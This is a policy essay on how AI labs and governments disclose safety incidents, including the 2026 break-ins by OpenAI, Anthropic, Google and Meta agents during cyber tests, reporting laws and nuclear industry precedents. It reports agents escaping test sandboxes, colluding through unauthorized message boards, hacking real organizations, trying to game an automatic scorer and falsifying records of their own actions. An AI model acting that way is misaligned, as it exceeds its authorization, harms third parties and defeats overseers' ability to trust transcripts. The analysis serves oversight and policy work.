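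Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models, detected the break-in to its systems itself. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating an alert about OpenAI's own agents, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that this match suggested the two companies were investigating the same incident.

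OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so OpenAI could hardly have warned other companies about the danger. The break-in began more than six weeks after the internal team's discovery in late May.

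The Australian case is harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the break-in and waited to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had logged the break-in by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it after about 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

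Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia was also slow. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing, but the agency first asked for details on 22 September, according to the Guardian reporting cited there.

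Journalists forced or hastened some of the disclosures. Meta confirmed its case on the day The Information reported it, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. Google confirmed its case after a Wall Street Journal report. Google said it had not announced the case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Gemini stopped each time, but only after entering another company's systems.

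### One contractor, four labs

The company Irregular tests models' hacking skills for leading labs before the models are released. Its tests produced the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed, and another that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins did not involve Irregular.

The tests were supposed to take place in a sealed simulation, but the models had access to the internet. One scenario used an invented company whose name matched a real website, and models from several labs mistook the real site for part of the exercise. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the later disclosures to the same issue that Anthropic had described on 30 July. An Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Axios in September that Google's case had the same cause.

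The labs describe that cause differently. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, and concedes that both could have checked the setup and read the transcripts more carefully. A source told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. If the public had seen only Meta's account, it might have concluded that Irregular alone was at fault.

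A single lab would have struggled to notice the problem because it was so rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular worked for all four labs, so it was better placed than any of them to see the pattern. But its staff would have had to distinguish real attacks from the huge number of simulated ones the models were supposed to carry out.

The companies shared the news quickly once somebody had spotted the problem. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. All four labs belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular don't mention the Forum's information-sharing channel in their accounts of the incidents.

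### Could an earlier warning have prevented a later case?

The published dates don't show that any lab knew about the fault in Irregular's tests and kept quiet while the fault affected another lab. Google's incidents happened in May, and Anthropic didn't discover its own until July. Irregular fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement, so Google's silence in August and September did not expose anyone to it again. Nobody has published the dates of the Meta and OpenAI tests.

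Earlier detection might have saved the victims of Google's model. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April. If it was the one with the shared company name, and if somebody had noticed it at once, Irregular could have corrected the scenario before Google's model attempted it in May, but both conditions are guesses.

OpenAI had a better opportunity in late May, when it saw its agents getting onto the internet from a closed test. It could have told the other labs and advised them to check their own agents. Anthropic found all its cases within two days of starting to look in July, and might have found any that had already happened just as quickly in June. The victims of those cases would then have known almost two months earlier. OpenAI might also have prevented the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins if it had acted on its own warning.

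Public disclosure worked this way in July. On the 21st, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to begin its review two days later. Anthropic's findings led Irregular to warn other labs. OpenAI also found the Medicare break-in through the wider review it started after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

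But a warning doesn't always prevent a repeat. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute began a cyber test in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. Models from two labs went beyond what the institute had authorized. OpenAI (2026) counts 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model, and reports that the institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The institute noticed on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI's announcement had described agents escaping from a closed environment, so it may have seemed irrelevant to people running a test with internet access.

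### What METR and Redwood added

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations, published a 91-page investigation the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free model use for their analysis.

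*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI describes the attempt to look up solutions as a primary driver of the agents' behavior, but notes that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were trying mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, a lab that only hides its answer keys better will not prevent the next attack.

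In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. This matters for every other incident here, because labs usually have to find incidents by reading transcripts, as Anthropic did. An investigator who relies on transcripts needs an independent way to check that they are accurate.

OpenAI limited the outside team's investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded its own investigation and its repair plans. The outside team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what before the attack, which is the part most relevant to late disclosure.

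OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the team's report. It allowed the report to include 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the team's private report to OpenAI had more than 100. The researchers write that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

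Even so, when the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back and provided more. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. METR has since argued for fuller independent investigations, which it admits could take months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that a narrower early investigation could establish basic facts sooner. Starting with the narrower investigation seems sensible, provided the lab doesn't choose which dates the investigators may examine.

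### What late disclosure costs

Late disclosure harms victims first. In Anthropic's most serious case, its model took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organizations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. A company that doesn't know its credentials were taken has no reason to change them, and a criminal can still use the weakness that let the agent in. In Australia, OpenAI knew for 29 days that it could help the agency repair its server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, but another intruder might have looked for them.

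Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. According to Anthropic's published account, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing that its target was real, but a newer test model stopped. ETV Bharat missed this difference when it contrasted Gemini with Claude and reported that Claude did not stop after realizing it was attacking real companies. Readers can correct the comparison only because Anthropic explained what each model did. Google released much less about its three cases, so outsiders can't examine its claim that Gemini behaved well in all of them.

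Politicians and rival companies have the same difficulty. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta in a letter how it isolates and monitors models during tests and who authorizes it to weaken their safeguards. Within days of OpenAI's first announcement, executives at other AI companies pressed it to explain its agents' behaviour, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a report but gave no date, and published it 36 days after the announcement. Until then, other labs had to decide whether to continue their own cyber tests without knowing why OpenAI's had gone wrong.

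That uncertainty wastes effort, because each lab has to search its own records and can do so much faster if it knows what another lab found. Irregular's customers could look for one scenario and one misleading name, whereas a lab that heard only that "a model had accessed the internet" might have had to examine every test it had ever run.

### Safety research that stays inside the lab

The same argument applies to labs' unpublished research on the safety of their own models. Toner's objection to using intellectual property as an excuse for secrecy is a reason to publish this research, though the Singapore Consensus's caution about drawing out dangerous capabilities supports withholding some methods.

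Both sides can cite OpenAI's work after the Hugging Face attack. Its researchers reviewed their training records and found that agents had sometimes communicated through unauthorized channels, and that serious cases became more common over one training run. They also found a problem with ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Many of the agents seem to have looked for a way to cheat because they were stuck on a task.

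Other labs can use these findings to check whether their own agents communicate more as training goes on, and to remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up. If each lab has to discover this for itself, some will learn it from an accident.

OpenAI reached most of these conclusions after the attack, so there is no evidence that it suppressed a finished study. But it already had a half-understood observation from late May. A short private note to other labs would have suited that observation better than a paper, because researchers don't normally publish a paper about one odd event and labs have little desire to publicize that their agents are getting out.

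Publication also has drawbacks. Some of the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, which helped them obtain the answers. It also convinced them that they had to fool a second check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. Labs that publish full details of a safety test must now assume that the model taking it may have read them. OpenAI also expects criminals to copy the way its agents worked together, and a detailed study of how the agents divided up the work could help criminals do that.

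Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason, although it has some merit. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited the excerpts from its agents' reasoning, and companies that copy models do want that kind of material. But a lab can publish the trend it found and the number of unsolved tasks without releasing thousands of pages of reasoning.

### Reasons to wait

Early reports can be wrong. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach traces how Hugging Face's account changed. On 16 July the company reported that the intruder had reached limited internal data and credentials. On 27 July it added findings about customers' content, and on 30 July it corrected a statement about which outside parties were involved. Anthropic also revised its count, reporting a fourth incident in September after its July review had found three.

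A false or exaggerated warning can make a company shut down a service unnecessarily. But Hugging Face's first notice was useful despite its gaps, because the company stated what it knew and that the investigation was continuing. OpenAI could have sent Australia a similar notice in August with the date, the affected page and the weakness its agent had used, then given a complete explanation later.

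The danger of helping attackers depends on who receives the details. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had privately told JFrog about a flaw in the JFrog software that OpenAI's agents were abusing. Publishing the flaw that day would have endangered JFrog's other customers. Telling a victim how an intruder got in carries much less risk, because the victim needs the information to close the gap. Publishing a victim's name can also be dangerous. Irregular wrote that the real website in its scenario lacked several common protections and that most leading models would find it easy to break into. Anthropic was right not to name the three organizations while they were still making repairs.

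None of this required Google to wait until September. By then Irregular had fixed its tests, the company says it had contacted the victims, and the public already knew how the same fault had affected three other labs. Google could have announced the number of incidents and the month they happened without naming anyone or describing a method.

Labs may fear, with some reason, that disclosing their failures will hurt them more than staying silent. OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their failures, which gave critics plenty to quote, while Google said little and had less to defend. Irregular faces a similar problem because its customers are the labs. It wrote in August that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, although Google had not yet confirmed its case. Such a contractor could agree with every customer in advance that it may immediately warn the others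 about a shared fault, without naming the lab that found it.

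## Confidential reports to governments

A government could warn every developer it knows of, including those outside the Frontier Model Forum, whereas a contractor such as Irregular can warn only its own customers. Labs now give governments a good deal of safety information that the public never sees, some because a law requires it and the rest under voluntary testing agreements.

### What the laws require

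California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

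These are the main rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
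| Other confidential material | Summaries of risks from the lab's own use of its models, normally every three months | The same | A full report on each model, by the time it goes on the market |
| What a lab may remove from public versions | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
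| Whether public-records requests can reach the reports | No | No | Possibly, subject to exceptions |

Both states also require a lab to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Both states count the same four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident". The first two are deaths or injuries that result from an outsider gaining access to the model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth can happen without any harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

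A dangerous capability is therefore not an incident in either state, so the invented lab whose unreleased model gives real help with a biological weapon has no incident to report. If the lab uses the model internally and assesses the risk of doing so, the finding should appear in its next confidential summary, perhaps three months later. When it releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, so rivals might first learn of the danger from the lab's website.

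Most of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents would probably fall outside the state definitions too, because nobody was hurt. The cases in which agents falsified records of their own actions come closer to meeting them. The EU code covers any "serious cybersecurity breach", with or without injuries, and gives the lab five days to report it.

The laws also start their reporting periods at different moments. Suppose a lab sees strong signs on 1 March that its model carried out a cyberattack that cost over $1 billion, and confirms it on 20 March. New York counts from the moment the lab has enough facts for a "reasonable belief", so the report would be due on 4 March. The EU deadline would be 6 March, because the code also covers incidents the lab suspects "with reasonable likelihood". California counts from "discovering" the incident. If that means confirming it, the lab would have until 4 April.

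The European reports also contain much more. The AI Office receives the full report on a model, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The report must cover developments that change the wider risk, for example a new training technique or a more efficient model design, which a competitor would want to know about. After an incident, the lab must eventually explain the cause, including the inputs that led to it, such as the prompts used in a jailbreak.

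### What the public can find out

In both states, a lab that removes material from a published document must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of material it removed and why. Readers then at least know that something is missing. The EU code calls for a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and its section on publication has no similar rule about removals.

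California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings from its Public Records Act. New York exempts the reports and summaries from its equivalent law, and an incident report stays exempt when the office that receives it passes it to another government body. The EU has no such blanket exemption. Anyone living in the EU can request documents from the European Commission, which can refuse in order to protect public security or commercial interests. A strong enough public interest can override the commercial exception but not the security one. The AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets. A journalist might therefore obtain part of a report from the Commission, but would be very unlikely to get any prompts it contains.

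The states will publish anonymous totals instead. California's annual reports begin in 2027 and New York's in 2028. Few developers are above the revenue threshold, so hiding a company's identity may be difficult. If a state received only one report in a year when one lab's accident was in the news, it would be easy to guess which lab had filed it.

### Testing agreements with CAISI and the UK

Government testers can learn of a capability much earlier than these laws require. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release and assess them afterwards. By then it had finished more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce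 and regularly give feedback.

OpenAI and Anthropic had held agreements since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI therefore tests models from all five developers that Tom's Hardware counts as the leading American labs, including xAI, which is not part of the Forum's exchange.

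CAISI said that the agreements support "information-sharing" but did not explain who shares what with whom. It did not say how long it keeps results, whether a company can stop it from passing them to another agency, or whether it may tell one lab what it found in another's model. FOIA applies to CAISI's records, but the exemption for confidential business information probably protects most test results, and courts have tended to apply that exemption broadly to material that companies hand over voluntarily.

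Even less is public about the British agreements. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft said the agreement was meant to test its most advanced models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. The institute is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom-of-information law applies to it, with exceptions for material supplied in confidence.

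Under California's SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deploying it, so a lab can send CAISI an unreleased model without having to publish anything. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counts as such a contract and forbids the lab from disclosing a result, the lab could argue that it need not report that result to California.

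### The voluntary pre-release review

President Trump's 2026 executive order created a second federal channel, a 30-day review. Companies can use it to give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but the government can't approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that by early August the White House had settled how the tests would work. But it did not publish the framework, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train its model to do well on them. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which agencies receive the results and what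 they may do with them.

### A clearing house for warnings

In June 2024 a group of researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system for reporting such findings to people who can act on them. They adapted it from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the procedure for reporting software flaws, and defined three roles within it.

The finder of a dangerous capability could be the developer, a company it hired to test the model, an independent researcher or a government tester. The finder sends the evidence to a coordinator, preferably a government office that Congress has chosen and protected by law. The coordinator decides which reports are serious and passes those on to defenders, including government agencies, other AI companies, and businesses such as cloud providers and DNA firms.

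In the proposal's cyber example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agency checks the result and can then work with the developer to use the model to find flaws, so that the operators of power grids or water systems can repair them before attackers have a similar model.

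Each report goes only to defenders who can act on it, because the plan depends on attackers not knowing about the capability or not having a model that has it. If a rival lab is about to release a similar model, this will soon no longer hold, which is a strong reason to send the report to rivals too.

A vague definition of a dangerous capability could lead cautious companies to report everything and overwhelm the coordinator with trivial findings. A single office that held every lab's most dangerous discoveries would also be an obvious target for foreign spies. The coordinator could reduce this risk by storing only a description of each capability and leaving the prompts with the finder until a defender needs them.

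When the proposal appeared, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their safety-test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the United States now has less of the proposed system in place than it did then.

### Does a warning reach rival labs?

Today's channels have finders, and several government offices could act as coordinators. They mostly lack a route from the coordinator to defenders outside government.

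| Channel | Can it carry a capability finding before any harm? | Who may receive it next | Known route to rival labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only in a summary of risks from internal use | For incident reports: the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | None |
| New York | Only in a summary of risks from internal use | Other government bodies | None yet |
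| EU code | Yes, in the report on the model | National authorities, in the case of incidents | None |
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Evaluators from other agencies | None announced |
| Pre-release review | Yes, for hacking skills | National security agencies | Unknown, because the framework is unpublished |

California's rules also make it harder for the state to warn rival labs. The state may pass on incident reports, but an early capability finding would appear in the internal-use summaries. The statute doesn't give the same permission for those, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to know. Under California's general records law, an agency that shows an exempt document to one outsider can lose the right to withhold it from others, so officials have a reason not to send a copy to a rival lab.

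The EU code seems to rely on labs hearing about one another's accidents. A developer has to update its report if a serious incident or near miss with "a similar model" undermines its case that its own model is safe enough. But the code doesn't tell the AI Office to pass on news of these incidents, and instead asks developers to follow media reports, research papers, social media and incident databases. A lab could comply and still not know that a competitor had reported the same problem to the AI Office a month earlier.

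No published account describes a government using one lab's confidential report to warn the others. Officials may have done so privately, but a lab that reports a finding today can't assume the government will tell anyone else, so it should still warn its rivals itself.

As a modest remedy, CAISI could tell every developer it tests that a recent model gave real help with a particular biological task, and describe a test for that capability, while leaving out the model's name and release date. This would carry little antitrust risk because the labs wouldn't be talking to each other.

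New York is in the best position to try this under existing law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office consider further reporting or publication rules, including "sharing plans and protocols". The phrase is vague, but the office could use it to ask labs how they will warn one another, or to set up its own alert service.

### When a warning creates a duty to report

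The new laws make it possible to check the Frontier Model Forum's warning about sharing that triggers a duty to report.

In California and New York the problem looks small. Suppose OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak that works on Google's model. Google has to report an incident only if it involves its own model, and a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause serious harm doesn't count as an incident. Google would have to report only if the warning showed that its model had already contributed to, say, a death, and the state would then have good reason to be told.

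The problem is more likely to arise in the EU because of the rule about similar models. If Anthropic confidentially told OpenAI about a near miss, OpenAI might have to update its own report and explain why to the AI Office. Warning a rival could therefore reveal Anthropic's near miss to a regulator, so Anthropic's lawyers might reasonably advise it to stay quiet.

A sharing contract could partly address this by letting the recipient describe the danger to a regulator without naming the source. The AI Office could also promise not to use such second-hand information to penalize the lab that gave the warning. The Commission has already taken a smaller step. It has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

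The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. That objection is weaker, because all three systems allow an incomplete first report. California and New York let a lab amend its report. Under the EU code, a lab should state what it doesn't yet know, update the report every four weeks and send a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### When officials keep a warning to themselves

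Officials have their own reasons for staying silent. For example, an intelligence agency may want to use what the lab has found. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software company about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The National Security Agency reportedly used a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling Microsoft. Hackers stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. The next month, other attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organizations hadn't installed it. An agency would face the same temptation to stay silent about an AI model that finds thousands of such flaws.

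Politics is another reason. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at a Commerce Department centre, apparently CAISI under a new name, to report informally to one of its offices. If political staff see test results first, they could delay a warning that embarrasses a friendly company or rush out a warning about one they dislike. There is no public evidence that they have done either. But the administration has had open disputes with Anthropic, and Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier CAISI director lost the job after four days amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

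Delays can also happen without bad intent. The UK's AI Security Institute took six days to tell OpenAI that a model had gone beyond its authorized limits in the institute's test. An official who isn't sure whether a finding is a trade secret may decide it is safest to do nothing. California officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing on a report, while New York's office only "may consider" them, which gives a worried official more room to act.

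A deadline would help with all of these, as it does with software flaws. A coordinator for AI could, for example, have 14 days either to send other developers a warning with the sensitive details removed or to record why it did not. An inspector outside the agency could then review those reasons in secret.

### When the government can impose secrecy

A US official can refuse to pass on a lab's finding, but usually can't order the lab to keep it secret. The government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. CAISI could therefore classify the results of tests it runs in a classified setting, and lab staff without clearance might then be unable to see the results for their own model. The government normally couldn't classify a jailbreak that the lab discovered by itself on its own computers.

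Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making them is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government declassifies it. On a literal reading, that includes a new and accurate weapon design that an AI model wrote for a safety tester, so the tester couldn't email it to engineers at a rival lab without legal risk, even under a strict contract.

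Courts have seldom tested the limits of this power. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions in any field, but only those in patent applications. If a defence agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the Patent Office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it. An applicant who breaks the order can lose the patent rights and go to prison for up to two years, while one who obeys can ask for compensation.

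A lab could receive such an order if it tried to patent a method that made a model much better at hacking. It probably wouldn't receive one for a jailbreak or a test result, since nobody needs a patent for those. For most biological and cyber findings, the government has to rely on the lab's agreement or on export controls like those it imposed on Anthropic in June. These controls limit who may receive the technology but don't classify it.

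### Whistleblowers

If a lab hides a danger, or an official ignores a report of one, an employee may be the only person able to report it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who do so, and from using a contract, including an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, to silence them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

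The new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that a company has broken a law. That may not help if the company has done something dangerous but legal. The new protection also seems to exclude outside testers, although they may see dangerous behaviour before anyone at the lab does.

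Covered employees can report a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee each month what they have done about the complaint, and inform their directors every quarter, though a director accused in a complaint doesn't get to see it.

If a dispute reaches court, the employee must first show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way anyway. This rule protects employees strongly, because they can rarely prove what their managers were thinking.

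New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so it should still protect some whistleblowers at AI labs.

The EU code protects a wider group, "any person" who learned of a danger through work for the company and told the authorities. But it lists this protection only as one example of a healthy attitude to risk. The EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers breaches of the AI Act, offers firmer protection. It can protect someone who goes public if the authorities don't act in time, or if the danger is imminent.

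SB 53 has no equivalent of that last step. An employee who warns a federal agency and gets no answer can try the Attorney General, but the new protection doesn't cover telling a journalist or a rival lab. There are good reasons not to let a single employee publish the prompts for a biological weapon. But the law could still protect an employee who waits a fixed time for officials to respond and then tells the safety team at another lab exposed to the same danger.

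## Nuclear operators' confidential safety reports

American nuclear operators have reported safety problems to one another in confidence since 1979 through an industry group, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its record helps show whether companies become safer when they share such information with one another but not with the public.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new nuclear plant in Ohio, and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor, describes the event from the control room in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. An operator realized what was wrong after about 25 minutes and closed a second valve, according to *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reactor was running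 at less than a tenth of full power, and no serious harm followed.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on a nearly identical reactor running close to full power. This time the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the core melted.

The manufacturer of both reactors, Babcock & Wilcox, knew about the first event. In testimony in the NRC's files, one of its engineers, a Mr Kelly, said he believed he heard about it the day it happened. He and a colleague urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions for such a leak, but it had not done so before the second accident. The warning didn't reach the operators because no organization had the job of studying one plant's near miss and telling the others how to respond. Nobody seems to have kept the warning secret on purpose.

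The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict federal ones. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to protect themselves, since another accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Joseph Rees named the standard study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared risk.

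A shared reputation can also encourage companies to hide damaging information. Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

INPO inspects each plant about every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) describes the process in detail because the commission was considering a similar body for offshore drilling. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies.

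An inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are INPO's own inspectors, a third are on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watch staff practise in a simulator. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two. Visitors who run similar plants know where to look for trouble, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants.

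INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Each November its president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. About 40 percent get a 1, another 40 to 50 percent get a 2, and most of the others get a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 has to explain the grade to the others there. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

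The meeting gives chief executives a personal reason to follow what happens in their plants. The chairman of American Electric Power told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors, but knew less about two of its coal units.

The grades also affect what the companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to their own plants. Its staff read the ratings at INPO's office but don't take copies, and NEIL charges less to insure plants with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had found equally good oversight, and none had ever tried.

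INPO gives the plant the full report, shows the chief executives all the grades, and shares the general lessons with the whole industry without naming the plant. Members must keep reports confidential and may not use them for commercial advantage, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The exchange excludes cost and power-marketing data. These rules resemble the Frontier Model Forum's use limits, but the Forum has announced nothing like INPO's inspections or grades.

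### When a plant ignored its peers

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters but found the owner's response unsatisfactory. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel INPO convened condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

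*Changing Business as Usual* treats this as the moment the industry learned that INPO had power. But more than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals, and INPO needed the regulator's help. Trout, drawing on Rees, writes that INPO caused the dismissals by leaking damning information to the NRC. INPO might have failed if it had kept all such information from the NRC.

If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require a plant to report, it must make sure that someone reports it to the NRC. The two organizations also meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants. Otherwise, INPO lets each plant decide whether to show the NRC INPO's evaluation of it.

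### Did the plants become safer?

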